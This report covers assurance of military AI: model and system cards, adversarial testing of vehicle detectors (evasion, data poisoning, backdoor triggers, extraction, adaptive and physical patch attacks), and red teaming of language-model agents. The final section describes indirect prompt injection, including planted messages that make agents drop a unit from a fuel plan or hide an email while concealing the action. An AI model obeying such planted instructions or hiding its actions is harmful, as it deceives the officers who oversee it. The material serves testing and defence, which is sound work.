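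Defence organisations have some choice over whether to require cards from suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers says they "can" build model cards into procurement, and calls for more consistent contract terms. Without such terms, one part of the ministry could ask a supplier for a full card while another accepted marketing material for the same model. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of military AI ethics cards, says the second part of the directive, which contains guidance, is not available to the public. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the rules work in practice.

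British intelligence agencies seem to be further ahead than defence. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes Bailo, a system that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ built to store models along with their cards. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review. One official called this documentation process "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated field. Officials who spoke about defence described its ability to assure AI as "nascent" and "not mature". The study drew on only 15 interviews across government and industry, so these comments show what some insiders think but are weaker evidence of how defence compares with intelligence overall.

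### Why a model card cannot replace a system card

A model card gives the detector's recall on test images, but the army cares about how many vehicles its analysts report. Suppose the detector finds 95% of vehicles in temperate scenes. The radio link loses the video of 5% of vehicles before it reaches the ground station, and busy analysts dismiss 10% of correct alarms. If these losses are independent, and analysts never spot a vehicle the model has missed, the share of vehicles they report is:

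95% × 95% × 90% = 81%

The model card is still correct, but the system falls well short of 90%. Even a perfect detection model would raise the total only to 85.5%, so the army should improve the radio link or the analysts' training first.

The model may also change when engineers install it. A developer might measure recall on a powerful computer and then compress the model so that it runs on a laptop in the ground station. For this reason, the Department of Defense manual has testers consider the effects of compression or conversion. It also points out that a military system will probably contain several models, and requires testers to look at their combined results. If the army added a second model to track each vehicle the detector finds, the tracker could have excellent results on its own card and still miss every vehicle the detector missed.

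A system card for the detector would therefore need to add at least the following:

- The exact version of each model, and any compression or conversion.
- The camera, radio link and computer, with the conditions in which engineers tested them together.
- The alarm threshold that units will use, and who may change it.
- What analysts see, what training they have had and how they should search in snow.
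- Known ways for the whole system to fail, and how to switch it off or return to an earlier version.

The developer can't complete such a card alone, because only the army knows how its analysts work. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at The Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald (2024) set out a template for British national security bodies that both the supplier and the customer help to fill in. The template takes up about eight pages, compared with one or two for the original model card. Its security section covers evidence on the supply chain, international cybersecurity standards and plans for hosting and managing data. In their scheme, the card feeds into an assurance case, the central document that brings together the evidence on whether a system is suitable for deployment.

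### System cards from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major language models. These cards report tests the companies ran or commissioned, often on dangerous knowledge, misuse and deceptive behaviour. A defence buyer can learn a lot from them about a model's general abilities and weaknesses.

The buyer also has questions that a card written for the general public is unlikely to answer. An officer who wants help planning fuel deliveries needs to know how often the model misreads a stock table, whether it detects that its road data is a week old, and what happens when the network fails. The answers depend on the army's own documents, software and staff.

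The public card may not describe the version that the military runs. A company could supply an older version, relax some refusals so that the model will discuss weapons, or connect it to different tools on a classified network. Any of these changes could affect the results on the card. Even if the model is identical, a public card for Claude covers the model, not the Maven platform through which US Central Command used it. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a public card still applies.

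The British directive requires defence teams buying a civilian robot or autonomous system that contains AI to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and to test whether performance drops. Buyers could treat language models the same way, asking the company for the exact version number, a list of differences from the public model and a note of which tests it repeated after making the changes. The directive also requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI built for the ministry, and teams may have to fill gaps in the evidence themselves.

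### Checking the developer's figures

Developers usually write their own model cards, and many have a commercial interest in the model. A card can mislead without containing a false statement, because the developer chooses the tests. The vehicle detector's developer, for example, chose a test with nine temperate scenes for every snow scene, and could have left snow out altogether. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's value depends on its creators' integrity, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They wanted buyers to combine cards with outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback.

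Still, a detailed card gives testers a specific claim to check, which is much easier to disprove than a vague promise of "all-weather performance". If a card says that a detector finds 65% of vehicles in snow, testers can film 100 snow scenes of their own, each with one vehicle. If the detector finds 62 of the vehicles, the developer's figure looks fair. If it finds only 40, the gap is too wide to put down to chance, and the testers should ask how the developer chose its scenes.

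Testers need access to do this. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to help programme managers write contracts that provide the developer's data, trained models and training methods in enough detail to evaluate its results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes its pilot platform, on which suppliers run their models against defence tasks. The ministry calls this "demonstration by doing" and intends to use it to sort promising products from weak ones. A good result there would not replace tests that use the army's own equipment and analysts. One official interviewed by Karner and colleagues wanted government to go further by setting the standards, having contractors check systems against them, and then validating the systems through its own or outside tests.

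### Keeping cards up to date

A card describes one version of a model, so it can become wrong as soon as the developer retrains the model. For the toxicity model in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, the developers had greatly reduced the first version's errors on identity terms by the fifth version. Anyone still relying on the first card would have avoided the model for a fault it no longer had to the same degree. It is more dangerous for an old card to list a strength that retraining has removed.

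CDAO's question about budgets is probably the most practical response, since updating a card means repeating the tests behind it. If the developer has money to retrain the detector every month but to test it only once a year, the card will be out of date for most of the year. The army could also record a digital fingerprint of the model file on the card and set the ground station to reject any model whose fingerprint doesn't match. This would stop units from using a new model with an old card, though it would not prove that the card is accurate.

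System cards need updating more often than model cards. If the army fits a new camera to its drones, the system card immediately becomes inaccurate, even though the model card still correctly describes the old tests.

### Secrecy

A model card that accurately describes a military model's weaknesses would also help an enemy exploit them. An enemy who learned that the vehicle detector misses 60% of vehicles in snowy woodland could hide its tanks there. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires a model built with classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, and detailed test results could easily be just as sensitive.

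Suppliers also keep some information secret. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal private training methods, and allowed them to limit disclosure about proprietary training data to basic information, such as its distribution across the relevant groups and conditions.

Even when secrecy justifies restricting who sees a card, it is a poor reason not to write one. The analysts who use the detector need to know about snow more than anyone. An army could keep a full classified card for testers, officials and users, and a shorter one for everyone else that gives the model's purpose, version and date of last test. Where security or intellectual property prevents full openness, the directive instructs teams to find other ways for people to understand the system well enough. For example, a security-cleared tester could check a supplier's data on the supplier's premises and report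 only whether the card is accurate.

The public gains little from a classified card. Outsiders can read the rules that require cards, but they can't tell how many programmes follow them or how good the cards are.

### Getting people to read them

Officials learn nothing from a completed card if they approve it without reading it. Powell and Oswald quote a warning of a "rubber-stamping exercise" if the organisations buying AI don't examine it closely enough. Some people in British defence also regard assurance as a delay. An official told Karner et al. that colleagues see it as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than rushing towards delivery.

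Many readers may lack the skills to question a card. The UK Ministry of Defence found that a shortage of qualified and experienced people was the biggest challenge across all its senior officers' statements. An official with no training in statistics could easily accept the 92% figure without asking how many of the scenes had snow.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards for civilian models, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But people might download a model because its card looks professional, without reading the section on the model's limits. Military users also often can't choose between models, so the finding is weak evidence about how an army would use its cards.

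GCHQ's two reviews are a more direct remedy, because they make particular people responsible for examining each card. An army could also require the official who approves a system to write down which limits on its use come from the card, which would be hard to do without reading it. For the vehicle detector, the official might write "not for use in snow, because recall there is 65%".

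## Adversarial testing of image and sensor models

Suppose the developer retrains the vehicle detector on plenty of winter video, and recall reaches 95% in every season. That figure applies to vehicles whose crews do nothing to avoid detection. An enemy crew could work out what the missed 5% have in common and make its vehicle look like that every time. Recall against that crew could fall close to zero while the average on the model card stayed at 95%. Testing in many kinds of weather and terrain helps only partly, because the enemy can add something that no tester listed.

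Matt Turek, a senior official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that someone who knows an algorithm can sometimes design a sticker that stops it recognising an object, or makes it label a tank as a school bus. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) says that adversaries may adapt to a system's weaknesses, which is one reason to keep testing it after it enters service.

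### The four attacks the Pentagon requires

Under the Department of Defense manual, survivability testing, which examines whether a system can withstand attack, must include evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example with the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deceives a working model so that it gives wrong answers | A crew covers its tank with a pattern that the detector doesn't recognise |
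| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data used for training, validation or testing | An intruder labels tanks as lorries in the training video |
| Interrogation | Queries the system to learn about it | Someone with a captured ground station checks which pictures raise an alarm |
| Extraction | Takes out the model itself or the data behind it | The same person uses the answers to build a copy of the detector |

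The entry for extraction follows the usual meaning in security research. The manual's glossary instead defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, which describes ordinary data processing and isn't obviously an attack. A programme that took the glossary literally could claim to have tested extraction without finding out whether anyone can steal its model. The manual doesn't set a pass mark for any of the four.

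Ordinary testing catches some poisoning. If an intruder's tampering lowers recall generally, the detector will score poorly on the independent test set. A backdoor is much harder to find because the attacker plants training examples that leave the model behaving normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a turret. Unless the test set contains that mark, the results will look fine.

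*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, describes testing every possible backdoor trigger as intractable. The committee instead proposes making the data hard to tamper with and using a separate monitor to track the model's performance in use. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects the failure.

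Tests for interrogation and extraction measure what an outsider can learn from a given number of queries. Testers might try to rebuild the model or recover its training images (model inversion). An enemy with a good copy of the detector can also practise evading it in private.

### How small changes fool a model

Researchers usually write an evasion test as a search:

find the change d, with size(d) ≤ e, that maximises L(x + d, y)

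Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of an image, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The limit e is meant to keep the change small enough that a person would still see a tank. A standard limit in research lets each pixel change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 3% of the range.

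A very simple detector shows why such small changes can work. It multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The tester may change each input by at most 0.05, and moves it down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change then lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and together they lower it by:

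100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

A tank that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1, so the detector raises no alarm.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the score is √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, a tenth as much, so the tank's score would almost certainly stay above zero. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For an image 100 pixels square, with 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the chosen changes shift the score by 50 and random ones typically by 0.5. A detector that works well with a noisy camera can therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

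Real image models often behave almost linearly over very small changes to the input, even though they are not linear overall. A tester who has the model can calculate the gradient, the set of slopes that shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The search then follows the gradient in small steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so testers report the share that the model still gets right under the attacks they ran. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for those items, since a better attack can only lower it. If the detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles in unaltered images and an attack hides 50 of those 95, its robust recall is at most 45%. The figure means little without the limit e, because robust recall equals ordinary recall at e = 0 and can only fall as e rises.

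### A test from start to finish

Testers first decide what the enemy wants, what it knows and what it can access. In a white-box test the attacker has the whole model, while in a black-box test it can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds "hidden-box" access, apparently for an attacker who can't query the model at all. A white-box test is the hardest case for the defender. For the vehicle detector, testers could reasonably assume that the enemy will eventually capture a ground station laptop with the model on it.

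The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions that a test's assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not match real threats, which would make the test less useful. Testing at several levels of access to the model partly guards against this, because the results show how much an enemy gains from each extra piece of knowledge.

Testers then limit how much the attacker can change. If the attacker has broken into the video feed, a limit on the change to each pixel is suitable. An attacker with a printed sheet can change a small part of the scene as much as they like, so testers limit the sheet's size and position instead. Testers should also have people look at the altered images, because a model hasn't clearly made a mistake if most people would give the same answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks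 Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that kept to the standard per-pixel limit of 8 steps in 255 and still turned a picture of a house into one that people overwhelmingly took for a road.

The testers then search for changes that hide vehicles from the detector. They start from many images and use several methods, because one failed search is weak evidence that no such change exists. Random changes of the same size are a useful comparison. If they hide just as many vehicles, the detector is vulnerable to noise in general.

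Tests should score defences on the outcome the army cares about. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to defend person-detection models against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to fool a model. Most of these defences try to find the patch and remove it from the image. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected detection best, despite being only average at locating patches. A tester who scored the defences on locating patches would therefore have chosen NAPGuard over the more protective NutNet.

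Zheng and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall across alarm thresholds into a score out of 100. Under attack, the 11 detectors averaged 31 without a defence and 77 with NutNet, whose worst result was 56. Another defence, PAD, averaged 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live drone video.

Developers often repair a model through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with the correct labels to the training data. The repair may not work against other attacks. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on their own large collection of patches, then tested them on a type of patch excluded from the training portion. One defence's average precision on the new type rose from 4 to 71 and another's only from 18 to 22, although both repairs would have looked successful if tested only on familiar patches.

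The retest therefore has to include new attacks and repeat the ordinary tests. The National Academies committee found that performance often falls as robustness improves, and that researchers don't understand this trade-off well even on standard datasets. If a repair raises the detector's robust recall from 45% to 70% but lowers its ordinary recall from 95% to 88%, the detector no longer meets the army's 90% requirement even without an attack. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, so the case for fielding should include both recall figures.

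The committee warned that too much adversarial training could make a model easier to invert, revealing to the enemy which attacks its developer had prepared for.

### Attackers who adapt

A real opponent will respond to a defence added to a model. Testers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they design with the defence in mind. The history of the field suggests that test results without such attacks are close to worthless.

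The best-known example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year relied on obfuscated gradients, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. These defences disrupted the slopes that an attack follows, for example by making them random or useless, but left the underlying weakness in place. The researchers designed adaptive attacks that worked against all seven. Later researchers broke all 13 defences they examined from 2018 to 2020 in similar ways.

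In the linear example, this would be like rounding the score to "alarm" or "no alarm" before anyone saw it. A tester who nudged one input at a time would usually see no change and might conclude that the detector was robust. An attacker who estimated the weights some other way could still shift the score by 0.5.

Newer defences have done slightly better. When Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed many of them. SAC failed easily, but PAD held up well. The researchers attribute PAD's resilience to its large, complex model, which makes attacks hard to optimise, and another defence's relative resilience to its randomness. These explanations are worrying because similar obstacles protected the defences of 2018 until someone found a better search method. The resilience of two others, Zmask and Jedi, has a more reassuring explanation.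 They look for properties that a patch needs to work, so a patch that avoids those properties loses much of its power.

Even careful testers can miss an adaptive attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses a defence against the recovery of training images. The researchers who evaluated the defence in 2024 varied several settings of the attack but never tried two particular changes together, and that combination exposed a weakness they had missed. The infrared camera in snowy woodland presents the same problem, but here an enemy has a reason to look for the untested combination.

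Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, which may be why so many evaluations skip them. AI could reduce the time and skill they require. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved greatly since March 2025, so these figures are better treated as minimums. AI will help both testers and attackers, though testers, unlike attackers, have to find every serious weakness.

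A certified defence avoids the race between attackers and defenders by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the changes covered are typically too small for a person to notice. For patches, developers have to assume their number and size. With one patch in the scene, the two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tried scored about 69 on one detector, compared with 87 for the best uncertified ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the 87 comes from one particular attack, and a better attack might lower it.

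Researchers have written about 9,000 papers on attacks against image classifiers but have found no satisfactory long-term defence, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025). An army should therefore be suspicious of any supplier who says its model can't be fooled, and should ask who has tried to fool it.

### Digital and physical tests

In a digital test, the tester alters the image file. In a physical test, the tester prints the pattern or builds the decoy, puts it outdoors and films it. The printer changes the colours, the pattern looks smaller from farther away, and the light and viewing angle vary. An attack that works perfectly in the image file may fail because of any of these changes.

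*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes the closest published experiment to the vehicle detector. Woo and Lee attacked a model that detects cars from above, with full knowledge of the model. They used a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around three sides of the car, and strips on two sides only.

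In the digital test, the strips on three sides worked best, cutting the model's objectness score (its confidence that an object is present) by an average of 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked best, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being consistently visible. Its objectness score ratio was between 0.197 and 0.343, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The two tests used different measures, so the gap between them can't be given as a single figure, but a tester who relied on the digital results would have chosen the wrong pattern for outdoor use.

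Woo and Lee also expected that simulating weather while designing the patches might make them more robust, but it didn't necessarily help and could even make it harder to find an effective pattern.

Zheng and colleagues measured how distance, light and angle change the effect of patch attacks. They photographed 30 types of patch with a phone at up to nine metres, in 540 frames. The detector's average precision under attack recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew. Brighter light also weakened the attacks. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

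One defence, PAD, also did worse outdoors. It was among the best three in digital tests, but many others overtook it in physical tests because it tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detector errors. Digital tests can therefore overstate how well an attack or a defence works, and subtracting a fixed percentage from the result cannot correct for this.

These experiments differ greatly from wartime conditions. A surveillance drone flies much further than nine metres from its target, although an adversary could also use a much larger pattern. The test targets were people and civilian cars, and none of the crews was under fire.

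An army testing its own detector could film each vehicle bare, under an ordinary camouflage net, under a printed pattern designed to fool the model, and under a random pattern of the same size as a control. If the random pattern hides the vehicle as well as the designed one, the design adds nothing beyond covering the vehicle. Decoys need separate trials because they test for false alarms, whereas camouflage tests for missed vehicles. A detector that finds vehicles under every pattern could still mistake an inflatable tank for a real one.

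These trials should include weather, because an enemy can wait for fog before moving. Testers should compare a vehicle under a camouflage net in fog with an uncovered one in fog. Otherwise they might attribute a failure to the net when the fog caused it.

A second sensor may help, since paint that fools a colour camera won't necessarily hide a tank's warm engine from an infrared one. But the benefit depends on how the system combines the two sensors' outputs. If it raises an alarm only when both detect a target, fooling either one is enough to hide the tank.

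### What GARD produced

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. Announcing it, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and better ways to test them.

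It left four public resources, according to DARPA's *GARD*:

- Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. It has 1,011 images and 60 types of patch.
- A Google collection of "test dummies", each of which represents a common idea for a defence, for self-study.

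ART began outside GARD, and DARPA (2021) describes the programme's work on the library as an effort to mature it into a standard. Armory uses ART to run the attacks. With these tools, testers don't have to write known attacks from scratch, but someone still has to design an adaptive attack for each new defence.

By March 2024 DARPA was winding GARD down and had passed some of its tools to CDAO. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek said that month that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences. That may well be true, but the programme hasn't produced the guaranteed robustness it was named for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. GARD's test tools seem to be its most lasting result.

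### SABER and testing in the field

DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), was a response to the concern that nearly all this work happens in laboratories. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems are "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

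SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to prospective contractors, lists eight places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the links that carry sensor data, the training database and the model. Hacking and jamming are allowed only if they degrade the AI, so simply cutting a drone's radio link wouldn't count.

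The SABER plan allows nine months for ground vehicles and another nine for drones, with four experiments in each period. DARPA expects each experiment to last at least a week and to vary how much the red team knows. The team will have to deal with several sensors at once. SABER does not cover generative models or the development of defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the vehicles.

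Bastian scores the red team with one number:

R = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The target is to raise R by 20% between the first and third experiments, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5, R is 2 whatever the weights. If the red team then halves its time and cost, T and C fall to 0.25. With weights of 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C, R rises by a third to 1 ÷ 0.375, or 2.67, although the vehicle still averages 10 km/h under attack. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but anyone deciding whether to field the vehicle should ask for P by itself.

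The drone version also contains a slip. The presentation lists the mission failure rate as the figure to divide by the success rate, which would make R fall as attacks improved. The general definition uses performance under attack, which avoids the problem.

SABER's plans and contracts are public, but few of its results are so far. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 and is leading work on physical attacks. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the most useful findings may never become public.

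Three months after the manual's requirement to test for the four attacks took effect, Bastian told contractors in his presentation that the Pentagon had no adequate tools for red-teaming AI in operations, no testing ground for it and no proper guidelines for certifying the teams. Programmes were therefore required to test before they could do it well. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he named the operational test office among SABER's partners, so SABER's methods could plausibly make their way into official testing.

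### CDAO's shared tools

Different Pentagon programmes were building their own test software, which often didn't work together, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is CDAO's attempt to give them a common set of test tools.

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory, along with a tool that compares datasets and looks for drift and another that shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images as a real sensor might, so a tester can separate failures caused by an enemy from those caused by the camera. HEART, a subset of ART, adds guides for defence users and an interface that needs little programming.

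For the vehicle detector, a test team could run standard attacks with HEART and then apply realistic blur with the toolkit, without writing much software. This should make results easier to repeat and compare. It could also lead a busy programme to stop testing once it has a good score on the standard attacks. CDAO's public documents describe what the tools do but give little information about how many programmes use them or what faults they have found.

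### Are small-change tests realistic?

Some experts doubt that an army can learn much from testing models with tiny changes to pixels. An enemy who could edit a drone's video directly could delete a tank from it and would have no reason to make subtle changes. The National Academies committee made a version of this argument in 2023. It found that much of the research assumes unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal security. It also considered the benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and thought that ordinary hacking often poses the greater threat.

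But the same committee gave several reasons to keep studying these attacks. An attack designed on one model often works on another, so an enemy could develop one on a similar model that anyone can download. The enemy could also alter the system's surroundings without touching the system, or learn about the model from its outputs. Hackers who break into the system may also gain access to the model itself.

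The linear example supports the reply, because the search that lowered the score by 0.5 also showed which way to push each input. An enemy on the ground can't adjust every pixel of a drone's video, but it can put up a painted sheet that pushes many of them in roughly the right direction. Woo and Lee made their patches with a digital search of this general kind, adding terms to keep the colours printable, and the patches still worked outdoors.

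A detector that withstands changes of up to 3% per pixel may still fail against a large patch, a net or a decoy, because all of these exceed that limit. Small-change tests are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. They are also easy to run, since they need computing time but no vehicles, aircraft or good weather.

For the vehicle detector, the army could run the digital search first and use the results to choose patterns for field trials. Most of the money should go on physical trials and on keeping intruders away from the model and its data. The trials with nets and decoys should go ahead even if the digital search finds nothing.

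## Red teaming of language models and agents

Testers know roughly what the vehicle detector's mistakes will look like, because it takes an image and returns boxes. The mistakes of a language model are harder to predict because it can take any text and returns more text, and an agent built on one can also search files, send messages and run programs. Much of the adversarial testing of such systems is red teaming, in which the team may play a careless user as well as an enemy. American testers have little official procedure to follow. The Department of Defense manual leaves out generative AI, and CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), which reports the findings of a Pentagon task force on generative AI, lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems that restricted the technology's use.

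Suppose an army wants an agent to plan fuel deliveries. Each morning the agent reads fuel reports from 30 units and messages about the roads, then drafts a plan. A logistics officer checks the plan and approves or changes it.

### What changes with open text

Testers of the detector could list terrains, weather and sensors, and count the combinations they had covered, but nobody can list all the requests the fuel agent might receive. An officer might ask for a plan in one line or paste in ten pages of messages, misspell a village, or use an abbreviation that means something else in another regiment. Testers can sort requests into types and sample each type, but they can't say what share of all possible requests they have covered.

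Open text also makes attacks easier. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) points out that altering images to fool a model still takes a lot of technical skill, whereas anyone who can type can attack a chatbot. This helps testers too, because a logistics officer or a doctor can join a red team without learning to program.

The same request can also produce different answers, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. One good fuel plan is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, even if the officer types the same words.

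Testers must then decide whether the model's answer is right. This is harder than spotting an image detector's mistake, such as a box wrongly drawn around a lorry, because two quite different fuel plans can both be sound. A simple program can check some things, such as whether a plan loads more fuel than the tankers can carry. An experienced officer can judge the rest, but only slowly, so testers often use a second language model instead.

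A judge's mistakes matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans are faulty, and the judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 sound plans. It reports 288 faults, nearly three times the true number, and fewer than a third of its reports are correct. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, suggest measuring a red-team exercise by precision and recall, as testers measure a detector. This requires people to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including the answers it passed.

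### Prompt injection

The fuel agent reads messages that its owners didn't write. If one contains an instruction to the agent, such as to leave a certain unit off the delivery list, the agent may obey it. This is called prompt injection. Researchers call it indirect when the instruction arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI agents for vulnerability to hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, this vulnerability arises because developers generally combine trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, without a clear boundary between the two. Telling the agent to ignore orders in messages may help, but that warning is part of the same input.

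CAISI tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. On the remaining tasks, which they had held back, their best attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings, including a bank. The model is long out of date, but the results still show that testing only known attacks can understate what a determined attacker could achieve, in this case by a factor of about seven.

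*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. One scenario used a fake marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from a summary. Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more capable models were not reliably more robust.

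Concealment would be a serious problem with the fuel agent because the officer sees the finished plan, not the long log of steps behind it. A plan that omits one of 30 units, with no note of the omission, looks much like a correct one.

The competitors could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that an enemy would probably lack. For this reason Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average the results of beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages are of little use for judging a model that an army might buy now.

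The finding about how attacks transfer between models may hold for longer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers with little time should probably start with attacks that have beaten robust models.

### How to run an exercise

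No official American procedure covers a whole exercise of this kind, but published exercises and critiques suggest the following steps for the fuel agent.

1. Define the use. The team writes down who uses the agent, what for, and what it can do without approval. The fuel agent can read messages and draft plans, but it can't issue orders. The test prompts should then fit that use, since, as Srivastava and colleagues warn, a success rate from unrelated prompts can mislead.
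2. List the harms. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want the people behind a system to state what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". Here that would include leaving a unit without fuel, sending tankers over a closed bridge, and revealing where units are.
3. Choose the participants. Logistics officers can recognise a bad plan, and security specialists know how to plant instructions. A new clerk is useful as well, because beginners misuse software in ways that experts don't think of.
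4. Set the access. Participants might be able to type requests only, or also to plant messages and read the agent's hidden instructions. The team records which, because a fault that needs inside knowledge is less urgent than one that anybody could trigger. It works on a copy of the system with invented units, so that no real tanker moves.
5. Write the scoring rules before anyone starts. A plan might fail if any unit drops below one day's fuel. The rules should also settle what counts as a duplicate and who decides disputes. In the competition, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the visible answer from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7.
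6. Rate severity separately from frequency. CAISI averaged the success of five attacks and got 57%, but the five ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. A rare fault that strands a battalion needs fixing before a common one that misspells its name.
7. Repeat the runs. The team runs each successful prompt many times, along with a sample of the unsuccessful ones, and keeps the model version, settings and full log. Otherwise nobody can tell a steady weakness from a fluke.
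8. Repair and retest. Developers fix the worst faults first. As with the detector, the team then retests with the old attacks, new ones and some ordinary work. An agent that rejected every message containing an instruction would resist prompt injection, but it would be useless, because messages about roads are full of instructions.

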